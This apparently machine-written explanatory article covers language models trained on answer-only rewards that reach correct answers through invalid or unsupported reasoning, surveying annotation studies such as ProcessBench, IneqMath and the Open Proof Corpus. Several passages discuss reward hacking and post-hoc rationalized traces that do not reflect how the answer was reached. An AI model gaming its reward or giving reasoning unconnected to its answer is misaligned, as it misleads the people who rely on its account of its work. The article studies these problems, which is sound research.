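# Correct answers from flawed reasoning in language models trained on outcome rewards

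## How outcome rewards work, and what a flawed correct solution is

A language model can reach the correct answer to a problem through wrong reasoning. Models that solve mathematics problems usually write out their working before they state an answer, but developers often train them with a reward that depends on the answer alone, so a solution with bad working can earn as much as one with good working. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. The step is invalid because digits are not factors, but a program that compares the result with an answer key gives full reward. Doron Zeilberger tells this example as an anecdote about a probability course in his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017). MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators on which the method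 works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The method would score 100% on a test made up of these four fractions, but on 13/39 it gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

### Rewarding the answer

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the series of steps it writes before its final answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward depends on the quality of the steps, which must be judged by a human annotator or a second model that imitates one. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made much the same distinction in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, and they counted the statement of the final answer as one of the steps that process supervision covers.

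Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Developers had commonly taken the score from a reward model, a neural network that estimates how good a response is. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a short verification function. For grade-school word problems, the function extracts the last number from the response and gives a reward of 10 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, regardless of what comes before that number.

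The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained on the same principle at larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward for the first version, R1-Zero, placed no constraint on the reasoning apart from a bonus for putting it between the right tags. Besides cost, the company had two reasons for this choice. It suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover, and it had found that neural reward models, including those that score steps, invite reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task any better. An answer key is much harder to exploit in this way. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

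### Equal pay for sound and flawed solutions

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model samples a group of solutions. Every solution then gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training makes its text more probable (if the number is positive) or less probable (if it is negative). For a group of G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

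$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples eight solutions to one problem. Two are sound, meaning that every step is valid and no needed step is missing. One has the correct answer but contains an invalid step. Five have wrong answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct solution gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77. The flawed solution therefore gets the same 1.29 as the two sound ones. Rewards of +1 and −1, or 10 and 0, would give the same values, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

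Under outcome supervision, DeepSeekMath assigns a solution's advantage to every one of its tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text). Training therefore reinforces the invalid step at 1.29, along with the good steps around it, and discourages any valid steps in the five wrong solutions. The paper also describes a version with process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step onward. A bad step then lowers the advantage of its own tokens and of those before it. Even a much cruder process reward, which gave a reward of 1 only to sound solutions, would lower the flawed solution's advantage in the example from 1.29 to −0.58 and raise that of the two sound ones to 1.73.

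How strongly a correct answer is reinforced also depends on how hard the problem is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If only one of the eight samples is correct, its advantage is 2.65, about twice the figure above, whether it is a real solution or a lucky guess. Lucky guesses plausibly make up a larger share of the correct answers on such hard problems. When all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem does not train the model to prefer sound solutions to flawed ones. This arithmetic doesn't show the effect of rewarding sound and flawed solutions equally over thousands of updates, since the mix of solutions that the model samples changes as it learns.

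### What makes a correct solution flawed

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, give a formal definition. Write a solution as a list of steps x₁ to xₙ with a predicted answer â, and let a* be the true answer. The solution is a flawed positive if

$$\hat{a} = a^* \quad \text{and some step } x_t \text{ is logically invalid.}$$

In a typical flawed correct solution, the model guesses the answer or skips part of the reasoning, though annotators who check solutions line by line distinguish as many as six kinds of flaw. Many papers call such a solution a "false positive", an older term used in this sense in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) use the term differently in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where a high false-positive rate means that a model asked to check proofs often accepts bad ones.

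The definition leaves much to the judgment of the person applying it, because models often write something false and later backtrack. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, which their wording defined to include any step that expresses incorrect information. Under the instructions to the verifier in *OPV* (2025), a system for checking long traces, a step counts as correct if a later revision properly repairs it. If a solution tries several approaches, one sound approach that supports a correct conclusion is enough. A long trace that OPV's instructions would accept could therefore count as flawed under the stricter wording of Uesato and colleagues.

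The term "good reasoning" causes more serious confusion because people use it to mean three different things: that each step is valid, that the argument is complete, or that the reasoning trace caused the answer.

A solution can be incomplete even if every line in it is true. Suppose a problem asks for every positive integer n with n² = 2ⁿ, and a solution tries 2 and 4, confirms that both work, and stops. Its answer is correct, but it hasn't shown that there are no others. If it adds "these are the only solutions", that sentence is true but unsupported. It is sensible to treat an unsupported step like an invalid one and count the solution as a flawed positive. Some grading schemes don't distinguish between errors and gaps. Shao and colleagues score proofs 1, 0.5 or 0 based on how serious the faults are: 0.5 covers both minor errors and omitted details, and 0 covers both fatal errors and critical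 gaps.

The steps a model writes may play no causal role in its answer, because the model may reach the answer before it writes any of them. Reasoning written to justify an answer already reached is called post-hoc rationalization, and its mathematics can be valid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes detailed, easily checked steps with no causal link to its answer. It also describes the reverse case, in which the answer depends strongly on steps that are vague or leave out something essential. Two sums show how validity and causal role combine.

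| | The trace produced the answer | The answer came before the trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Every step valid** | The model works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 and gets 408 from the sum | The model recalls 408, then writes out 340 + 68 |
| **Some step invalid** | The model cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 that way | The model recalls 1/4, then writes the cancellation as its explanation |

The outcome reward is the same in all four cells. A careful reader can tell the top row from the bottom one, but not the left column from the right, because the text within each row is identical. Identifying the column takes an experiment, such as cutting the trace short and seeing whether the model still gives the same answer. A flawed trace can still reflect how the model reached its answer, as in the bottom left cell, where the answer came from the bad step.

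### Thirty percent of what

Researchers who agree on which solutions are flawed can still report very different figures for the same data. The flawed share is the number of flawed positives divided by the number of solutions with a correct final answer. In the eight-sample example, it is one in three, or 33%. The same flawed solution is 12.5% of all the samples. If every solution has ten steps and the flawed one has a single bad step, one of the 30 steps in the correct solutions is invalid, or 3.3%.

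Papers do not always give the information needed to convert between these figures. The proportion of all samples that are flawed positives is the model's accuracy multiplied by its flawed share. With a flawed share of 30%, flawed positives make up 27% of all samples at 90% accuracy and 6% at 20% accuracy. Converting a per-step error rate into a per-solution rate requires the length of the traces. If 3% of steps are invalid and the errors fall independently, about 26% of ten-step solutions and about 78% of fifty-step solutions contain at least one invalid step. A model that writes longer traces can therefore have a higher flawed share even if its error rate per step is no higher.

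A false positive rate also depends on which solutions are checked. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva models, defines its false positive rate as a share of correct answers, but its 30% figure covers only a selected group of them. Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 sampled solutions has the correct answer, was 84.5% for a mid-sized model on a set of competition problems. The Minerva team then selected the problems where a majority vote among the samples failed and only one sample had the right answer. About 30% of those correct samples were false positives. These were the correct answers most likely to be flukes, so the 30% rate should not be applied to Minerva's correct answers generally. After removing false positives, the team still estimated Pass@256 at above 68%. Because Pass@K, the same measure for any number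 K of samples, includes false positives, there is a stricter version called CoT-Pass@K or Verified Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both a correct answer and valid reasoning.

### The early history

Researchers trained models on whatever reasoning reached the right answer before the term RLVR existed. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a rationale and an answer for each problem, discarded the rationales that ended in a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest and repeated the process. They assumed that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. A small test gave this some support: on questions that the model had answered correctly both with and without the training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale higher. For problems the model failed, the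 team gave it the correct answer as a hint, collected a rationale and left the hint out of the training example. This step, which they called rationalization, trains the model on justifications written after the answer is known. They also noted that on a test with five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time however bad the reasoning, and they left open how to filter out bad reasoning in such settings. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) later reported that training on every rationale with a right answer brought no meaningful improvement on logic problems, where guessing often succeeds.

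A month after STaR, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued in *The spectrum* (2022) for supervising process instead of outcomes. Many of the tasks they cared about, such as forecasting over decades, produce no outcome in time to train on, and they expected capable systems to learn to game any outcome measure they were given. They conceded that training end to end on results almost always does better on any single metric, and that the history of machine learning favoured outcomes. RLVR's success on competition mathematics supported that concession. But in late 2025 Shao and colleagues, at the company that had trained R1 on final answers, wrote that a model can reach the correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", and they turned to training a model to grade whole proofs.

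## What human annotators find when they check each step

The most direct way to find out how often correct answers come with bad reasoning is to have people who know the mathematics read the solutions step by step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had annotators do this for grade-school problems in their 2022 experiment. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), of Alibaba's Qwen team, extended the method to Olympiad problems in *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error. They built it to test how well AI systems find mistakes, but because half of the solutions have correct final answers, it can also be used to measure how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning at four levels of difficulty.

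### ProcessBench

The solutions came from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Models divide their text into paragraphs differently, so the team had one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, re-divide every solution into logically complete steps. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. For each solution, they marked the first wrong step or reported that there was none. Wrong steps included bad calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications that affect the solution's validity. The team asked only for the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows can be valid even though it uses the wrong value.

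Even these annotators were unsure how to solve some Olympiad problems, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three people read each model solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it, and the team kept it only if three verdicts matched. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions.

| Problem set | Level | Flawed among correct answers | Flawed share | First three annotators agreed (items with an error / without) |
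|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 66.7% / 95.9% |
| MATH | High-school competition | 94 of 500 | 18.8% | 59.4% / 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 161 of 500 | 32.2% | 52.8% / 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 259 of 500 | 51.8% | 47.8% / 80.1% |

The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning rises steeply with difficulty, but this can happen even if models don't get lucky more often on hard problems. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by a flawed route on 3% of attempts, whatever the difficulty. If it finds a sound solution on 60% of attempts at easy problems and 5% at hard ones, the flawed share rises from about 5% to about 38% because sound solutions are rarer.

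All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, and their solutions averaged between five and nine steps. Later reasoning models write far longer traces with a lot of backtracking, so the shares in the table are weak evidence of the rate in a current model.

Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. This balance does not change the flawed share, which is computed only over solutions with right answers, but it does distort any figure computed over the whole set, such as the 26% of Omni-MATH items that are flawed positives. The team also spread the sample across models so that neither the strongest nor the weakest dominated, and left the least accurate models out of the two Olympiad sets. Each share is therefore an average over a chosen mix of models. The team saw no model with a notably higher share than the others, so the choice of mix is less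 of a concern.

The discards could matter more. Three annotators who think a solution is sound agree automatically, but three who think it is flawed must also pick the same step. If all five annotators rejected a solution, two at step 2, two at step 3 and one at step 5, it would still be dropped from the dataset. Consistent with this, the last column of the table shows that annotators agreed much less readily on items with an error. The discards probably removed flawed solutions more often than sound ones, which would make the published shares of flawed solutions too low. If the 30% discard rate applied to correct answers on Omni-MATH, the 500 survivors came from about 714 solutions, and the true share could lie anywhere from 36%, if every discarded solution was sound, to 66%, if every one was flawed.

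### Six kinds of flaw

ProcessBench gives the location of an error but not its type, which its team thought too hard to label consistently. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied error types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with an outcome reward and sampled four solutions to each of 170 problems from MATH, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, an easier American competition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which bad reasoning had reached a right answer. Four doctoral students then read the solutions, using search engines and language models for help, and assigned each flaw to a category on the list or to "other". The team used these labels to revise the list into six categories.

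| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the problem asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is | 21 |
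| Miracle steps | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct value, x = 73, on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the case of largest area happens to be the equilateral one | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

Under this scheme, the 16/64 cancellation counts as a numerical coincidence. Because an AI system drafted the categories, they may partly reflect the kinds of errors that system tends to detect. They also differ a good deal in seriousness. The most common category, neglected preconditions, includes omissions that a student could repair in a few words, but a miracle step offers no argument to repair. Mang and colleagues suspect that in many miracle steps the model reproduced an answer memorized during its earlier training.

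In a separate set of human labels for the same model, 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) had flawed reasoning. The breakdown by problem set combines this model with a sibling trained with a process reward. Across both models, the flawed share of correct answers was 14% on MATH (44 of 316) and 53% on OlympiadBench (124 of 236), an increase similar to the one in ProcessBench. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the differences, though, since the share was slightly higher on AMC (45%) than on the harder AIME (41%, from only 71 correct answers).

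### A correct answer to a functional equation

One of the outcome-trained model's solutions contains three of the six flaws. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, that satisfy

$$g^{f(n)}(n) + f^{g(n)+1}(n) = f(n+1) + 1 - g(n+1)$$

whatever the value of n. The exponents stand for repeated application, so f²(n) means f(f(n)). The only such pair is f(n) = n with g(n) = 1.

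The model starts by guessing. It tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, substitutes n = 1 and gets 2 = 1. It then tries f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n and gets 4 = 2. Next, it presents f(n) = n with g(n) = 1 as a different approach. Nothing in the failed attempts leads to this pair, so Mang and colleagues call this a miracle step. Both sides of the equation now equal 2 at n = 1, and the model concludes that the pair works for every n, which is inductive overgeneralization. It could have checked the general case in one line, since both sides simplify to n + 1.

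The hard part of the problem is showing that no other pair works. The model supposes that another solution exists but considers only the case where g(n) = 1 for all n, which reduces the equation to f²(n) + 1 = f(n+1). It then substitutes f(n) = n, misreads f²(n) as n², and gets n² + 1 = n + 1, which is false for every n above 1. From this the model concludes that f(n) = n must be the only solution, although the calculation, if correct, would show that its answer is wrong.

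Mang and colleagues classify the misreading under outcome irrelevance because it doesn't change the final answer. That fits the misreading itself but understates the problem with the argument around it. With f²(n) read correctly, the line becomes n + 1 = n + 1, which only confirms the known pair again and rules out nothing. The answer is right, but the solution contains no valid argument for half of what the problem asks.

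### Harmless slips and flaws that carried the answer

Two solutions to an easier problem in the same paper show how much the role of an error matters. A process P reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. Applying P six times takes an unknown point S₀ to S₆ = (−7, −1), and the task is to find S₀.

The outcome-trained model undoes the three parts of P one after another but counts each part as a full application of P, so it undoes P only twice instead of six times. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still correct because applying P twice returns every point to where it started. The model never mentions this property in its solution, and the same method would fail on most other processes.

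The sibling model's solution derives that P sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), shows that applying P twice returns the original point, and concludes that S₀ = S₆. It then gives (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check. Both solutions contain an invalid step and a correct answer, so both are flawed positives under the formal definition in *FAPO*. But the second would still be a complete proof if its bad line were deleted, while nothing would be left of the first without its bad steps.

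Some human annotators count every reasoning error, while others count only errors that the final answer depended on. The first rule gives a higher share of flawed solutions, which is one reason the annotators' figures are hard to compare.

### Stronger models on problems chosen for flaws

To see whether stronger models make the same mistakes, Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They collected one solution per problem from each of four leading models of September 2025 and had human annotators grade them. Among the solutions with correct answers, the annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 from GPT-5 (14%), 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (48%). The o4-mini figure is the least certain because its solutions were so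 terse that annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether a step was wrong or just missing.

Some of the flaws were small. One problem was to find the last digit of the sum of the 2,023rd row of a triangle of numbers. Gemini and Claude found that a key quantity took the same value at 21 as at 1 and stated, without proof, that the pattern repeats. The n-th row sums to 2ⁿ − n, whose last digit does repeat every 20 rows, so a sentence or two would have completed the proof. On a geometry problem with four points on a line, none of the four models' solutions covered the different orders in which the points could lie.

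Another problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab.$$

Claude found the pair (1/2, 1) by trial, tried a few others without success and said it was the only solution. This is correct, and a standard inequality proves it. The arithmetic mean of two positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so the left side is never smaller than the right, and the two are equal only at that pair. On the same problem, GPT-5 ignored the possibility of a zero denominator, and o4-mini made a substitution error.

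The four percentages don't estimate how often these models' correct answers are flawed in general, because the test kept only problems that the small model could answer correctly but never justified. This rule favours problems whose answers are easier to find than to prove. In the pair-counting problem the answer is 1, so a solver who finds one pair and gives up gets the right answer. The rule also excluded every problem for which the small model produced even one sound solution, and stronger models presumably reason best on those. The set can't measure progress either, since the small model's flawed share on it is 100% by construction. The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's result, 4 of 29, is about 5% to 31%. The test does show that the strongest models available in late 2025 still produced flawed positives, including some with plain errors.

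### Reasoning models on competition problems

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, annotated solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen team's reasoning model QwQ-32B, both trained on outcome rewards at scale. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 problems, of which 146 ask for an answer that can be checked against a key. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review by different people. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

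The models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly, and the annotators found 58 of those solutions sound. The other 59 (50%) were flawed, though this share varied widely by source.

| Source | Correct answers | Sound | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 52 | 28 | 46% |
| OpenMathReasoning (problems from an online forum) | 52 | 30 | 42% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 | 0 | 100% |

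The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws, but in its results table that is the share of sound solutions. The flawed share is therefore 42.3%, as above.

The result for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) makes sense because its problems are mainly exercises in proof. Even when a problem asks for a number or a function, a contestant can often guess the answer from small cases, and the difficulty lies in proving it. A model that guesses well but proves badly will have a flawed share near 100% on such problems. Guessing was the main error in 34% of the flawed solutions in the dataset, and broader logical fallacies were the main error in 60%. The remaining 6% or so were errors of calculation, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities.

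The solutions average only about five steps, but both models are known for traces of thousands of words, so the annotators seem to have judged the finished write-up rather than the full trace. A write-up can omit a justification that the model worked through earlier or make a guess look justified, so the share for the full traces could be higher or lower.

### Sampling many solutions

Developers often have a model write many solutions and keep the best. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filters out flawed solutions, using six open models, three from the Llama family and three from the mathematical branch of Qwen. The models wrote up to 256 solutions per problem, a reward model selected one, and annotators checked it. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether measured by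 correct final answers or by solutions that passed the human check, but the gap between the two measures did not close.

The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was substantially higher when the team scored the models by Pass@K, which gives full credit for a lucky answer and makes one more likely with each added sample. The share also rose with problem difficulty, as in ProcessBench.

The annotators looked for omitted steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, and could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. The errors they flagged were often serious. One solution stated its answer without any calculation. Another assumed particular values of an unknown function without giving a reason, and a third calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847.

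On AIME problems, the general-purpose Llama models reached a larger share of their correct answers through flawed reasoning than the mathematical models did. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, mainly because the latter skipped steps and made more logical errors. ProcessBench found no such contrast between its models. The difference may come from how Wang and colleagues selected solutions, since they used a reward model from the Qwen family to pick them from 256 candidates, on one hard set of problems. They did not test models that write long reasoning traces.

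### Annotation of the models of 2026

Step labels for newer models are rarer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many subjects. The models had to number the steps in their working. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

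Physicists annotated only 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated where the first error lay in every solution, so GPT-5.5 helped to judge its own work. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and his decision determined the label for 16 of the 24 flawed positives. The physicists and the AI systems agreed on whether a solution had an error in 79% of the cases they both covered. When both named a step, they named the same one only 51% of the time. A pilot with six human annotators had similar results, with pairs agreeing on whether there was an error 86% of the time and on its exact position 43% of the time. People are evidently better at recognizing that a solution is flawed than at locating the flaw, so the share of flawed solutions is more reliable than data on where errors occur.

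Yeadon and colleagues also classified the 24 errors by their effect. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were corrected before the model reached its conclusion. Seven were in side remarks, and another seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the requested result. Only two, found in 1.3% of the correct solutions, undermined the argument for the answer.

One of those two questions asked whether the frequency of a violin's vibration goes up or down when the player adds a mute. The model argued "down" from the vibration's amplitude instead of its frequency. The answer was still correct, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many numbers in a list are below 14. The model claimed that the nonzero numbers come in identical pairs. The two that matter are different, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was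 correct.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other models, where most erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. Language models labelled how the steps of a trace depend on one another, with some manual checking. The pattern makes sense for long traces, where a model can try something, fail and move on.

The fall from 50% in MathOlympiadEval to 16%, or to 1.3%, does not establish progress between 2025 and 2026, because the studies covered different subjects and treated gaps in reasoning differently. Yeadon and colleagues counted a false claim even in an approach that the model later dropped, but they did not count a plausible claim that lacked a proof. Guo and colleagues did count such gaps, which, along with guesses, probably account for most errors on Olympiad problems. Under Yeadon and colleagues' physics rule, a solution that found the right pair of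 functions but only asserted that there were no others could pass as free of errors.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 150 new problems in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*. Of the 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less out of 10, and the researchers describe these as lucky guesses. This rate measures something different from the higher figures above. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the steps against a short human-written outline of each solution, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

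The score starts at ten times the fraction of valid steps. It loses up to 3 points if the solution is much longer or shorter than the outline, and up to 5 points for the first error, with a larger deduction the earlier the error occurs. A ten-step solution of the expected length with one invalid step can't score below 4, so it is never among the 66, even if the whole argument depends on that step. The 6.6% therefore includes only very bad solutions, and the share of flawed solutions would be higher if it were based on the same judge's step labels.

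### When the answer key is wrong

All these figures assume that the answer key is right, which is a weak assumption for hard problems. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically meaningless reference answers. They used corrected answers for the questions they kept. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks with newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6-Sol and found that the question, the answer key or the grading program was at fault in 148. The audit covered only final answers, so it doesn't show what share of these models' correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. One of the six benchmarks includes a method for scoring the steps, but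 the team did not use it.

An error in the answer key raises the measured share of correct answers with flawed reasoning in two ways. Sound solutions don't match the key, so they aren't counted as correct. And if the problem is well posed, any solution that does match the key must contain an error, because valid steps would not lead to a wrong answer. ProcessBench guards against part of this by discarding solutions with a "wrong" answer in which annotators could find no mistake. These made up fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on Olympiad problems.

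### The missing comparison

Some of these researchers blame outcome rewards for the flaws they found. Guo and colleagues call the flaws a sign of reward hacking, and the ProcessBench team took its results to suggest a limitation of training on final answers. Step annotation can show that flawed positives exist and, with enough care, sort them into kinds, but it can't by itself support a claim about their cause, because each of these datasets describes what finished models write. If the flawed share is 50% after training, it could have been 30% before, meaning training made matters worse, or 70%, meaning training helped.

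Outcome rewards can't be the only source of correct answers with flawed reasoning, since Google's Minerva produced them in 2022 without any reinforcement learning. The rise in such answers on harder problems would appear in any model that finds sound solutions less often as difficulty increases. Comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either, because the two differ in size, in the text they learned from and in several stages of later training. To isolate that effect, researchers need to examine the same model on the same problems before and after training, or train two copies that differ only in what earns the reward.

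## What experts find when they grade whole arguments

Labelling every step of a solution is slow, and annotators often disagree about where it first goes wrong. It is simpler to have a grader judge whether the whole solution justifies its answer. If a program has already checked the final answers, comparing its scores with the grader's over many problems shows how often a model reached a correct answer without justifying it.

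Let A be the percentage of problems on which a model gives the right answer, and B the percentage on which it gives the right answer with a sound argument. The gap is A − B percentage points, and the flawed share is (A − B)/A. Papers usually report the gap, which can make a weak model look good. A model that gets only 7% of problems right can't have a gap above 7 points, however bad its arguments are.

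Comparing the two scores is fair only if the prompt asked for a full argument. A model asked only for a number may give three correct lines of calculation that an examiner would mark down for missing steps, so researchers who make the comparison usually tell the model to write out a complete solution.

### Inequalities with guessable answers

Some problems have answers that are much easier to guess than to prove. One example uses the quantity d(s, t) = √(s² + (1 − t)²) and asks for the largest constant C for which

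$$d(a,b)+d(b,c)+d(c,a) \ge C$$

holds for all real numbers a, b and c. Setting all three to 1/2 makes the left side 3√2/2, or about 2.12, and that is the right answer. But this calculation shows only that C can't be any larger. A proof must also show that the left side never falls below 3√2/2, whatever the values of a, b and c. The standard route uses Minkowski's inequality, a general form of the rule that a straight line is the shortest path. With x = a + b + c, it shows that the left side is at least √(x² + (3 − x)²), which is smallest at x = 3/2, where it equals 3√2/2.

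The example comes from the training set of IneqMath, which Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. IneqMath's test set has 200 new problems written by IMO-level medallists. About half require finding a constant, as in the example, and the rest require choosing the correct relation, such as ≤ or ≥, between two expressions. The team prompted 29 models to solve the problems with "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps".

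| Model | Right answer (A) | Right answer and sound steps (B) | Gap in points | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 65.5 | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 49.5 | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 54.5 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 44.5 | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.0% | 2.0% | 40.0 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 34.5 | 92% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 16.0 | 43% |

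Grok 3 mini has the largest gap, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a higher flawed share. Most of the flaws were missing steps in the argument. Across all models' solutions, right or wrong, 85.0% had a logical gap, 59.7% drew a general conclusion from a few special cases, and only 6.8% contained a miscalculation.

AI judges gave these verdicts because having experts read every solution would have taken too long. One judge checked the answer, and four others each checked for one kind of flaw: reasoning from special cases, logical gaps, careless approximations and wrong arithmetic. A solution had to satisfy all five. On human-labelled solutions, the judges agreed with the label 91% of the time on average, but the arithmetic judge agreed only 71% of the time.

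A solution must pass all four step judges, which makes the test stricter than any single judge. If each judge wrongly failed 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail at least one. Correcting for that would raise Grok 3 mini's score only from 6.0% to 7.4%, so false alarms at that rate don't explain the gap. The grading standard explains more of it, since the logical-gap judge also failed solutions for vague derivations and skipped transitions that a lenient examiner might accept.

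The flawed share of 43% for o3 is probably too low for the test as a whole. Sheng and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens by default, and some ran out of tokens before finishing. The problems that o3 finished within the limit were probably the easier ones. With a higher limit, its score for right answers with sound steps levelled off at about 31%. The limit affected Gemini 2.5 Pro most, with only 7.0% of its answers right and 6.0% right with sound steps. In a separate experiment on a random sample of 40 problems, it got 43% right with sound steps.

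Multiple-choice questions make guessing easier still. On the problems that ask for a relation, picking at random scores 16.7% and always picking the most common option scores 26%. Medical exams have the same weakness. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) describes a medical model trained with GRPO on multiple-choice questions and warns that models can reach the correct option through incorrect reasoning. The model scored 87.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but that score measures only whether it chose the correct options. Clinicians would have to read the explanations behind its correct answers to estimate how many relied on flawed reasoning.

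### Contest answers with proofs attached

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 human judges mark 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect over four weeks. The judges had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. The instructions defined which small omissions a correct proof could contain, to keep the judges from being too strict.

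The team could directly compare answer accuracy with proof validity on 112 of the problems, which came from 2025 contests that ask only for an answer, including AIME. Judges looked only at solutions with the right answer and decided whether the argument proved it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy. When the team also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, which left o3 with a valid proof for 59.5% of its answers.

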